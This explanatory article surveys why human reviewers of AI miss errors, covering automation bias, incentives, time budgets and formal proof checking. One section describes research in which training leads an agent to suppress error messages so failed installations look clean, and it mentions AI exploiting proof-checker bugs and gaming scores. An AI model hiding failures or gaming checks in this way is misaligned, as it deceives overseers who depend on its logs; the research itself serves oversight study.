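# What limits human oversight of AI: cognitive capacity, information, time, fatigue, automation bias or incentives

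## What human review of AI involves, and six ways it can fail

In human oversight of AI, people monitor an AI system, judge what it does and correct it. Review is the part of oversight in which a person looks at a particular output or action and accepts, corrects or rejects it. Companies use human reviewers to train AI models, to stop AI agents from doing damage and to check AI-written work before anyone relies on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of any system that the Act classes as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by twenty researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law, defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harms from the system less likely or less severe.

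Reviewers often miss errors, and the right fix depends on the cause. A training course would do little for a reviewer who was rushed and needs more time, or for one who never saw the relevant log and needs access to it.

### Four review jobs

In the first job, human raters say which of a model's outputs they prefer, and the developer trains the model on those preferences. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes this process in its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*. If many raters mistakenly prefer the same kind of bad answer, the model learns to produce more of them.

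An AI agent takes a goal and carries out the steps itself, for instance by editing files or running commands. The reviewer either approves steps as they come up or watches the run and intervenes. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied this in a computational biology laboratory. They worry that an agent can act so quickly, and across so many systems at once, that a small mistake may already have altered data or deleted files by the time somebody looks. They distinguish auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time, and steering the agent as it works.

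A reviewer who checks finished AI-written work, such as code or a research paper, can usually reread it, so the task may be easier than watching an agent. But the reviewer may know little about the work's context. UK AISI expects that auditors of AI-written code will often be unfamiliar with the code they review.

When doctors, caseworkers and recruiters decide cases with AI advice, the overseer is typically the system's user, who checks its output and makes the final decision, as the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc observes. Researchers have a useful baseline here, because the same person could have decided the same kind of case without the AI.

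### Six causes of a missed error

Cognitive capacity is what a rested, motivated reviewer with all the evidence and ample time could detect. It has two parts, processing limits and expertise. Processing limits are the bounds on everyone's attention, working memory and reasoning. They could explain why a programmer reviewing code misses a fault that appears only when five parts of a program interact, since the programmer has to hold the state of all five in mind. Expertise is knowledge and skill in the subject, which an employer can train or hire. A lack of it could explain some of the failures around IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that Watson suggested chemotherapy unsuited to the patient,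 particularly in rare cancers, and that many doctors lacked the understanding to challenge it.

Hiring does not always solve a shortage of expertise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of a judge who must decide how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether a later agent is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims. Human experts disagree about such questions. Breaking the question into smaller ones helps only if people can judge the pieces more reliably than the whole, and the paper leaves open to what extent they can.

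Information is missing when the reviewer doesn't have evidence that exists or that someone could produce. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisors could override it, but according to the EDPS, the way it presented results made it hard to tell whether a category suited the individual. A careful advisor could have approved a wrong category because nothing on the screen showed it was wrong.

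Time pressure means that reviewers have too little time to use the evidence and ability they already have. For example, after an automated system flags a social media post, a moderator has seconds to assess the harm in it and could easily miss anything that depends on context.

Fatigue is the decline in performance that builds up over a spell of work. It includes the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch for them. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, reportedly watched a television show on her phone. A decline in vigilance after long stretches in which the car needed no help could explain the lapse. But the case is poor evidence for fatigue in particular, because boredom or weak incentives could also explain it. Investigators found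 that Uber's design did little to detect a distracted driver, which is why weak incentives are a possible cause.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. The EDPS's classic case is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still made the decisions but frequently followed the tool. That alone does not seem enough to show bias, since the ratings they followed may have been correct. Showing bias would require knowing what officers did when the tool was wrong, and having some idea of what they would have decided without it.

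Incentives are the rewards and penalties that make careful checking worth a reviewer's effort, or fail to. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the differences. Staff were supposed to validate the notices. Many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. In the EDPS's account these employees had the understanding and the formal power to stop a bad notice, which makes Robodebt a cleaner case than most. (Making it worth people's while to look carefully can itself be expensive.)

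These six deliberately leave out one familiar failure, the overseer's lack of power to change a decision. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an effective overseer needs power over the system, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar, add self-control. Missing information and much of capacity fall under access to the facts, while incentives affect intentions and fatigue weakens self-control. Power is separate from all of these. Some local managers in Poland discouraged or forbade advisors from overriding the algorithm, and when an advisor saw a wrong category but could not change it, oversight failed even though the advisor had detected the error.

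### The test for a bottleneck

Most of these cases fit several causes at once, so a list of plausible causes does not show which of them mattered. The Polish advisors also had heavy workloads and little training, and the oncologists were short of time and tools.

A factor is a bottleneck if relaxing it, while the others stay fixed, would raise the share of errors that reviewers catch. To test whether time is a bottleneck, researchers can plant known faults in the material, give a random half of the reviewers twice as long, and compare the share of faults each half catches. If the shares are the same, time was not a bottleneck, even if reviewers felt rushed. Epidemiologists define causes similarly. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause of a case of disease as something without which that case would not have occurred when it did, given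 that other conditions are fixed.

The other conditions must be held fixed because the effect of easing one limit can depend on the others. Suppose an agent has deleted records it should have kept, and only a long log shows this. The reviewer has one minute and a short summary. Ten more minutes with the summary would not reveal the deletion, because the summary doesn't mention it. With the log but still only one minute, the reviewer would leave most of the log unread.

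As an invented example, suppose a reviewer in this position catches 10 of 100 such faults, and that providing only more time or only the log leaves the figure at 10, while providing both raises it to 80. The 70 avoidable misses are all due to lack of time if the reviewer already has the log, but all due to the missing log if the reviewer already has the time. An experiment that starts with the original reviewer and changes one factor at a time would therefore find no bottleneck, even though lack of time and the missing log both limit the reviewer.

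The same problem arises in milder form wherever causes interact. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke, and 12 for those who do both. Without smoking, the last group's rate would fall from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of its cases. Without drinking, it would fall from 12 to 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The shares add up to 142% because some cases needed both causes. So nobody can sensibly divide missed errors into, say, 50% automation bias and 30% fatigue and conclude that 20% is left for everything else. Rothman and Greenland describe people who made this mistake about cancer, arguing that workplace exposures could not cause much of it because the percentages attributed to smoking, diet and alcohol left little for other causes.

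Their other example is that certain strains of chicken develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, while a farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain and varies the feed will attribute it to diet. Studies of review can differ in the same way, and each can be correct for the reviewers it covers. A laboratory that recruits students of similar skill and varies the deadline will find that time matters, whereas a firm that compares junior with senior staff under one deadline will find that expertise matters.

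In 1975 Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow distinguished performance limited by resources, such as effort, from performance limited by the quality of the data. The course handout *Resource Allocation Theory* reproduces their curve, in which performance rises as a person puts in more resources, then flattens once the data become the limit. Most tasks have both a rising and a flat region. More time might help a reviewer in the first minute, but by the tenth the reviewer might need more information instead.

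### Sensitivity, criterion and base rate

Reviewers sometimes suspect an error but let the output through anyway. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes noticing a possible error from being ready to object to it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight.

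Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells faulty outputs from sound ones, whatever their readiness to object. The criterion is how much evidence of a fault they need before objecting. Let H be the share of faulty outputs to which a reviewer objects and F the share of sound outputs to which they object, that is, the rate of false alarms. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

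sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.8) is about 0.84 and Z(0.05) is about −1.64. A larger d′ means the reviewer discriminates better, and a larger c means the reviewer needs more evidence before objecting.

The last factor is the base rate, the share of reviewed outputs that are faulty. For example, three imaginary reviewers each check the same 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty, a base rate of 2%. Ana catches 80% of the faults and objects to 5% of the sound outputs. Ben has the same sensitivity as Ana but a stricter criterion for objecting, so he catches 50% of the faults and his false alarm rate is about 0.6%. Chris also catches 50%, but has Ana's false alarm rate of 5%.

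| Reviewer | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 | 4 | 49 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 6 | 2.49 | 1.24 |
| Chris | 10 | 10 | 49 | 1.64 | 0.82 |

A manager who counts only missed faults cannot tell Ben from Chris. Chris is worse at seeing faults, and training might help him, whereas Ben sees them as well as Ana does but hesitates to act on what he sees. Any study that reports misses without false alarms has the same problem, because its results don't show whether reviewers failed to see faults or were reluctant to report them.

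Is Ben wrong to hesitate? That depends on what mistakes cost. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derives the best criterion from the payoffs of the different outcomes, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about people who check AI-assisted work: the right setting depends on the base rate and on the costs of misses and false alarms. In the simplest version, a reviewer should object when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a sound one, where

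β = (sound outputs ÷ faulty outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

With 980 sound outputs and 20 faulty ones, the ratio of sound to faulty is 49. Under the standard assumption of two bell curves with equal spread, Ana's criterion is best if a miss is about 18 times as bad as a false alarm, and Ben's is best if a miss is a little over twice as bad. If the two errors are equally bad, a reviewer with their sensitivity should catch only seven or eight of the 20 faults. An employer who treats a needless objection as no less annoying than a missed fault should expect competent reviewers to catch roughly that many. Incentives can therefore change how many faults reviewers catch by shifting their criterion, even if their capacity stays the same.

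The base rate also affects how likely an objection is to be correct. Of Ana's 65 objections, 49 are mistaken. If half of the 1,000 outputs were faulty, the same H and F would give 400 catches and 25 false alarms, and she would look far more reliable. Experimenters often plant faults at a much higher rate than occurs in real work, because they need enough of them to measure detection. Their reviewers may therefore adopt a criterion that nobody would maintain on the job.

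Benk and Miller show that an AI's advice can shift the criterion without a detectable change in sensitivity. They had 290 people in Britain judge whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some got no help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time (alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring alternatives), and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Compared with no help, all three kinds of recommendation lowered the criterion, by 0.19 to 0.34, while exploring without a recommendation did not change it significantly. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, but each person made only 20 judgements, so the study could have missed a modest difference in sensitivity. The criterion here also governed when people declared a theme present rather than when they objected to the AI. Benk and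 Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were lay people who differed in how much they knew about the task, so the result may not carry over to professionals.

A shift of this kind is not always a bias, but it becomes a fault when the reviewer defers to the AI more than its accuracy warrants. In the model in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, a person using an automated classifier does best by keeping two criteria and accepting a case as a signal more readily when the classifier has flagged it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt them when it is less accurate. (That paper counts following correct advice as a hit, so its "liberal" reviewer accepts easily, whereas a low criterion in the table above means objecting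 easily.)

### The AI Security Institute's five bottlenecks

*AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: judgement that is biased and shifts with context, values that differ between people and are disputed, limited attention and throughput, weak counterfactual reasoning, and verification limited by the supervisor's expertise. The group, which includes cognitive scientists at the UK AI Security Institute, uses "bottleneck" loosely to mean an area that needs research, not a factor that has passed a test like the one above.

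Two of the five limits closely match causes among the six. The limit on verification is the expertise part of cognitive capacity, and the limit on attention and throughput combines processing limits with time pressure. Difficulty with counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have happened if the AI had acted differently, seems to be another processing limit, though such reasoning may also depend on evidence the reviewer doesn't have.

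Biased judgement includes more than automation bias. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal from an overlapping group, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues mention anchoring, in which an early figure pulls later estimates towards it, and the habit of ending a search at the first answer that seems good enough. Either can affect a rater who compares two answers, even without an automated suggestion to defer to. The proposal adds that researchers have rarely applied the literature on such biases to the judging of open-ended text.

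None of the six causes covers contested values. Two raters can disagree about an answer because they want different things from it, and in that case there may be no error to miss.

UK AISI's research agenda also covers fatigue and missing information, which the list does not name. UK AISI notes that when nearly every item a human auditor sees is fine, it is hard to stay alert for the rare failure. Auditors also may not be allowed to see relevant material that is privileged or sensitive, so the agenda suggests tools that redact or paraphrase it. The agenda treats slower rating as a trade-off, since raters who reflect for longer produce less training data. It cites work suggesting that people should decide quickly on very hard choices as well as very easy ones. Whether raters of AI outputs do so is listed as an open question, as is whether people with an AI assistant tend to ignore it or follow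 it slavishly.

The agenda also assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle know. This assumption sets aside the problem of values and lets researchers score a reviewer as right or wrong, which the bottleneck test requires.

The five bottlenecks do not include pay, targets or penalties. That is understandable in a programme about how people judge, but it leaves a gap in explaining why reviewers miss errors at work. Gaube and colleagues include incentives, and warn of productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. Robodebt's staff worked under similar targets, and more attention or expertise would not have changed what those targets rewarded.

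## What models of checking predict

Simple models can predict how more time, pay or evidence would change the share of errors that reviewers catch. Each of the four models below isolates one limit and mostly leaves out the others. If a model's prediction fails in some workplace, something else was probably limiting reviewers there.

### A time budget

As an illustration, suppose AI agents produce 120 code changes a day, a team has six hours of reviewer time, and a full check takes 12 minutes. The team can fully check 30 changes, a quarter of the total, or give every change three minutes. Which catches more faults depends on how quickly faults come to light. Say the chance of catching a fault after t minutes is

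1 − exp(−t/6)

A 12-minute check then catches 86% of the faults in the changes it covers, but it covers only a quarter of the changes, so the team catches about 22% of all faults. Skimming every change for three minutes catches 39%.

Now suppose the reviewer finds no faults in the first 5 minutes, because they first have to work out what the change is for, and the same curve starts after that. Skimming then catches nothing, while fully checking a quarter of the changes still catches about 17% of the faults. The best length for a check is now a little over 11 minutes. A team can find out which curve applies by planting faults and recording when reviewers find them.

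The model assumes that reviewers stay fresh and willing all day, and that they cannot tell in advance which changes are risky. The second assumption matters a lot. If reviewers could pick out a quarter of the changes that held 60% of the faults, full checks of that quarter would catch 52% of all faults, even on the first curve. The break-even point is a quarter that holds about 46% of the faults. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) use experimental data to reach a similar policy, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the uncertain ones. Also showing people the AI's prediction added almost nothing. The weakness of such a policy is that nobody checks the cases where the AI is confident but wrong.

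*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors do serious harm, gives reasons to doubt that more accurate AI would ease the limits on reviewers' time. Accuracy can reduce the work of judging each output, but the follow-up work depends only on how many outputs people accept. If each accepted change in the example also took reviewers a minute of follow-up work, they would have about two minutes left to check each one and would catch about 28% of faults instead of 39%. Handing the follow-up work to another AI creates more output for an accountable person to verify. People also disproportionately miss rare errors, so very accurate output can take more work to verify.

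On the first curve, halving the number of changes to 60 would give reviewers six minutes for each and raise the share caught from 39% to 63%. If a team tried this and the share barely changed, time was not the main limit on its reviewing.

### Paying people to check

A reviewer who cares only about pay and effort will check an output if

error rate × chance of a catch × reward for a catch ≥ cost of checking

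Suppose a check takes $1 worth of a reviewer's effort and catches 80% of faults. If 10% of outputs are faulty, the reward for catching a fault has to be at least $12.50 to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. If 0.1% are faulty, it has to be at least $1,250.

A reviewer who checked everything at the lower error rate would earn the reward about once in 1,250 outputs, so the firm would still pay an average of $1 per output.

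Incentives for checking become expensive when the firm pays for correct results instead of for catches, perhaps because it cannot tell who caught what. To make $1 of effort on checking worthwhile, it must offer $1,250 for every correct output. Since 99.9% of outputs are correct without any checking, the firm pays nearly $1,250 per output, almost all of it for work the AI got right on its own.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, describe what they call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which motivating people to oversee an AI becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, a rational firm may then delay adopting the better AI, rely on it alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, even when a person and the better AI together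 would produce the best results. An earlier paper, *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), models a related choice, in which an organisation weighs an AI's better-aligned decisions against the need to keep a human motivated to learn about the problem.

Bastani and Cachon's result also implies that firms should prefer an AI whose failures are predictable. Suppose an AI makes errors on 1% of tasks, all of them in a recognisable tenth of the work. Reviewers would need a reward of $125 per catch if they did not know this, but only $12.50 if they did, and they could then ignore the other nine tenths. Cachon adds, in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, that making inspection faster or easier will help. In the formula, halving the cost of checking halves the required reward.

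Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the result. In their model the AI errs with probability p. The reviewer chooses a level of effort e, which has a cost, and corrects an error with probability q(e). The final output is therefore correct with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e))

The employer can see whether outputs are correct but not how much effort the reviewer makes. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the employer must pay at least C/p to sustain a given level of effort, where C is a constant that depends on that level. Spot checks on a random sample of outputs don't help, because the sample also contains few errors.

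Yin and colleagues prove that the cost still grows without limit as errors become rarer under any pay scheme that depends only on accuracy and never pays less for a correct output than for a wrong one. But their lower bound for this general case is much weaker. For a risk-neutral reviewer, it is proportional to log(1/p), which only triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while 1/p grows a hundredfold. Because this is only a lower bound, it leaves open whether any scheme's cost grows that slowly.

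The model also assumes that pay can't be negative. If a firm could fine a reviewer $1,250 for each missed fault, it would need to pay a wage of only about $1.25 per output at the lower error rate, with $1 covering the effort and 25 cents covering the fines a careful reviewer would still incur. Few people would accept those terms, although the threat of dismissal may have a similar effect.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small random share of tasks and pays reviewers a bonus for correcting it. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error, a $25 bonus makes checking worth $1, however rare the AI's own errors are, and the employer pays about $1 per output on average. This works only if reviewers cannot recognise the planted errors without doing the check, so the paper suggests reusing real mistakes that people corrected in the past.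 Its experiments, on survey and protein data, assume that workers choose their effort as the formula predicts, so they do not test whether bonuses motivate real people.

Reviewers also act on what they believe the error rate is, and they may be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how workers who misjudge an AI's capability choose their effort. With a reward of $100 per catch, a reviewer who knows that 2% of outputs are faulty will check, because a check is worth $1.60. A reviewer who thinks the rate is 1% won't, because a check seems worth only 80 cents. A firm could get the second reviewer to check by publishing the error rate, without raising pay.

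The incentive model predicts that reviewers on fixed pay check less as errors become rarer, and that a large enough reward reverses this. The first prediction would fail if such reviewers checked just as hard at an error rate of 0.1% as at 10%. The number of missed errors can't test the model on its own, because when errors are rare, reviewers also need stronger evidence before they flag one. Records of which files reviewers opened, and for how long, could separate the two explanations, because a reviewer who needs stronger evidence still opens the files, while one who finds checking unprofitable does not. A later section covers experiments on effort and reward.

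Better pay would not remove the time limit. The reviewers with 120 changes and six hours could still fully check at most 30 of them.

### A partial view

A reviewer with plenty of time and good pay can still judge only what is visible. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out how this limit affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on raters' preferences.

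An agent's run is a sequence of states s, with a true value G(s). The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log, and forms a belief B about which sequences s′ might have produced it. The run's value in the evaluator's eyes is the average over that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Given two runs, the evaluator usually prefers the one with the higher G_obs, and more reliably when the gap is larger. The training algorithm is built on the false assumption that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats G_obs as G. With enough data, it finds the policy (way of behaving) that maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs. The developer wanted the policy that maximises J, the average of G.

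The main theorem follows from simple bookkeeping. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates a policy's runs, and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underrates them. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

If neither the truly best policy nor the one that training selects is best on both measures, moving from the first to the second raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side grows. This requires E⁺ to rise, E⁻ to fall, or both. A rise in E⁺ with a higher J_obs is "deceptive inflation", in which the agent looks better than it is. A fall in E⁻ with a lower J is "overjustification", in which the agent gives up real value to make its good work visible. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

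In the paper's example, an agent earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, software for running computations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. Hiding a failure carries an extra penalty because people dislike it. For illustration, suppose that penalty is 5 points and the installation works half the time. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure.

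| Agent's behaviour | Value if the installation works | Value if it fails | True average | Average in the evaluator's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs errors | 11 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hides errors | 11 | −9, but looks like −1 | 1 | 5 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors, even though the evaluator dislikes hidden errors and judges each log sensibly given that belief. In general, with an extra penalty of r, training favours hiding them whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 50% here.

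More suspicion fixes this case but can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the installation works only 20% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers and collect 1 point. An evaluator who is 80% suspicious values the log from that policy at −7. Trying to install CUDA with full logging is worth −1 on average, and the evaluator values it at −1 too. Training therefore favours the attempt, even though it will probably fail, because the full log proves the agent hid nothing. In a milder example from the paper, the agent prints long logs that the user doesn't want.

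Lang and colleagues show that training sometimes improves when the algorithm accounts for the evaluator's limited view. If the algorithm knows exactly what the evaluator believes on seeing each log, it can recover the true values except for differences that never affect the evaluator's choices. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the algorithm cannot learn from feedback how people value each case. In four small simulations, the adapted method found the best policy three times, once by luck, while ordinary RLHF never did. Real developers would not know the evaluator's beliefs exactly.

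The theorem assumes a single evaluator with fixed values, unlimited comparisons and a log that depends only on what happened. An agent that also writes its own summary could make the evaluator's feedback worse. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator doesn't know how the agent behaves. An ideal reasoner who knew this exactly would give correct feedback on average, even without seeing a log. Real evaluators could get somewhat closer to this by auditing a few runs in full and adjusting how suspicious they are.

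The model predicts that extra minutes with the same log will not improve judgements, but that access to the hidden part will. It would be wrong if evaluators who saw the full record ranked runs the same way as those who saw only the log. Testing the claim about training is harder because researchers must train AI systems on both kinds of feedback and compare how often the systems hide failures. The best-known experiment on AI systems that learn to mislead raters gave people limited time, and researchers dispute what it shows.

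### Checking against doing

Much of the hope for human oversight rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. This is clearly true of some problems. Finding the two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number can be very hard, but anyone with a calculator can check a proposed pair. Checking is easy here because the checker needs no evidence beyond the answer itself, and it is clear what counts as correct.

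Neither condition holds for the claim that a large program has no security holes. A reviewer who finds none may have missed one, and ruling them out could take longer than writing the program did. Checking the result of a long experiment may likewise mean running the experiment again. When people disagree about what counts as a good answer, as they do about evidence of scheming, a reviewer has no fixed standard to check against.

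Mathematicians have found a way to avoid much of the human checking. The number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the AI model Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis and published the result on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there was no paper. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read the code.

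The Lean community certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that had to hold: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement and no other, and the proof is valid. Computers can do nearly all the checking for the last three, but people have to check the formal statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had already done so.

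The part that humans must check is short. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of statements in the release, which also covers a broader family of functions. The statement for the zeta function alone takes only a couple of lines: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½.

Even that was easy to get wrong. The first version that the mathematician David Loeffler announced did not exclude s = 1, where the zeta function has no value. Functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Lean's version has an arbitrary one there. Two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. The value happens to be about −0.977, so the omission was harmless, but if it had been 0, the statement would have been trivially false and no one could have proved it. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove than intended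 would be more dangerous, because the computer would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

People also have to trust the checking program. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in Lean's core and in other proof checkers, after AI models became good at finding them. Some developers worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one try this unless somebody had asked it to. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more independent checkers, and Breitner built one that comes with a proof of its correctness. The community used several checkers on the Riemann proof. Work on checkers is a much better use of effort than reading one long proof, because the same checkers can examine every later proof.

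Software can benefit too, but its requirements are often harder to state. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any data under a gibibyte. The guarantee is short and useful, but a program that returned every file unchanged could satisfy it without compressing anything. A reviewer has to notice what the theorem leaves out and look for other evidence, such as the test suite the converted library also passed.

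Formal proof moves human review from the output to the specification. The model predicts that mistakes will then depend on how long and subtle the specification is, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. Researchers could test this by planting faults in formal statements. If experts missed them as often as they miss faults in ordinary code, much of the advantage of formal proof would disappear. Torres (2026) also points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that a checked proof doesn't explain itself. It is therefore less help to someone who needs to understand the work.

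*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the comparison between checking and doing to the whole economy. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying it can fall. A growing share of work therefore becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms still use AI for this work because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. Verification may become even scarcer if automation removes the junior jobs in which future experts learn.

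Catalini and colleagues are probably too pessimistic about work that people can specify formally, since volunteers checked 17 million lines in about a day. A proof checker follows fixed rules and avoids the problem they warn about, that an AI used to verify another AI may share its blind spots. Their argument is much stronger for work without a formal specification.

Firms can also verify too much. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners decide how much AI capacity to buy and how much to spend on verification, such as hidden tests that stop an agent from getting credit for code that only seems to work. More verification reduces the effort that agents divert to chasing a score. But when firms share no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would make society better off. With a common risk, verification has the further benefit of making losses less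 likely. Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification improves welfare even in cases where adding verification without cutting capacity would not. A regulator who relied on this model would therefore look at how firms divide their spending between the two, as well as how much they verify.

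## Experiments with wrong AI advice

To test whether wrong advice causes mistakes, researchers can give people an aid that deliberately gives wrong advice on certain cases. They then compare those people's decisions with decisions made on the same cases without the aid. If people judge a case correctly on their own but get it wrong after bad advice, neither limited capacity nor missing information can explain the mistake, at least for those people and cases.

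The comparison does not show why the advice had its effect. Some people may have stopped looking at the evidence, which is automation bias in the strict sense. Others may have looked but trusted the advice over their own judgement. If the adviser is usually right, deferring to it may be sensible rather than biased.

### Flight simulators

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did much of the early work on automation bias in the 1990s, using simulated flight. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Skitka warned them that the aid sometimes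 made mistakes, but that the other instruments were always accurate.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Both groups could see the same map and gauges and had ten seconds to respond before a gauge returned to normal.

The aid also gave six wrong instructions. On average the students followed 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the map or the gauges contradicted the aid each time. This kind of error has no direct baseline because people working without the aid receive no instructions from it.

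Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. They also underestimated how often the aid announced events, guessing about 81% on average when the actual figure was 94%.

Skitka tried to find out whether the students had ignored the gauges or had read them and believed the aid anyway. In a study that removed the need to look, seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Skitka told them how reliable each source was and varied the figures. The students generally followed the more reliable source, and they showed no significant preference for the computer when the two were equally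 reliable. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor also produced no general preference for the computer, although people leaned towards whichever source indicated that they should act, especially when doing nothing seemed dangerous.

Skitka concludes that people in the simulator failed to look for contrary evidence, rather than seeing it and dismissing it. That is plausible, but imagining an emergency with written reliability figures is very different from monitoring a busy screen. A person can also glance at a gauge without taking in what it shows. If Skitka is right, designers could prevent many errors by putting the contrary evidence next to the advice, which is much easier than persuading people to distrust machines.

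### Two studies without an unaided baseline

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The suggested rating was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main test. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

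The 60-point drop among the inexperienced radiologists doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did, because the study compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. Suppose these radiologists would have been right 75% of the time on their own. Then correct advice raised their accuracy by about 5 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 55. If they would have been right only 30% of the time, correct advice raised it by about 50 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 10. The published figures are consistent with both cases. In the first, the wrong advice caused most of the misses, while in the second the radiologists mostly lacked the skill to rate the images and the AI usually made up for it.

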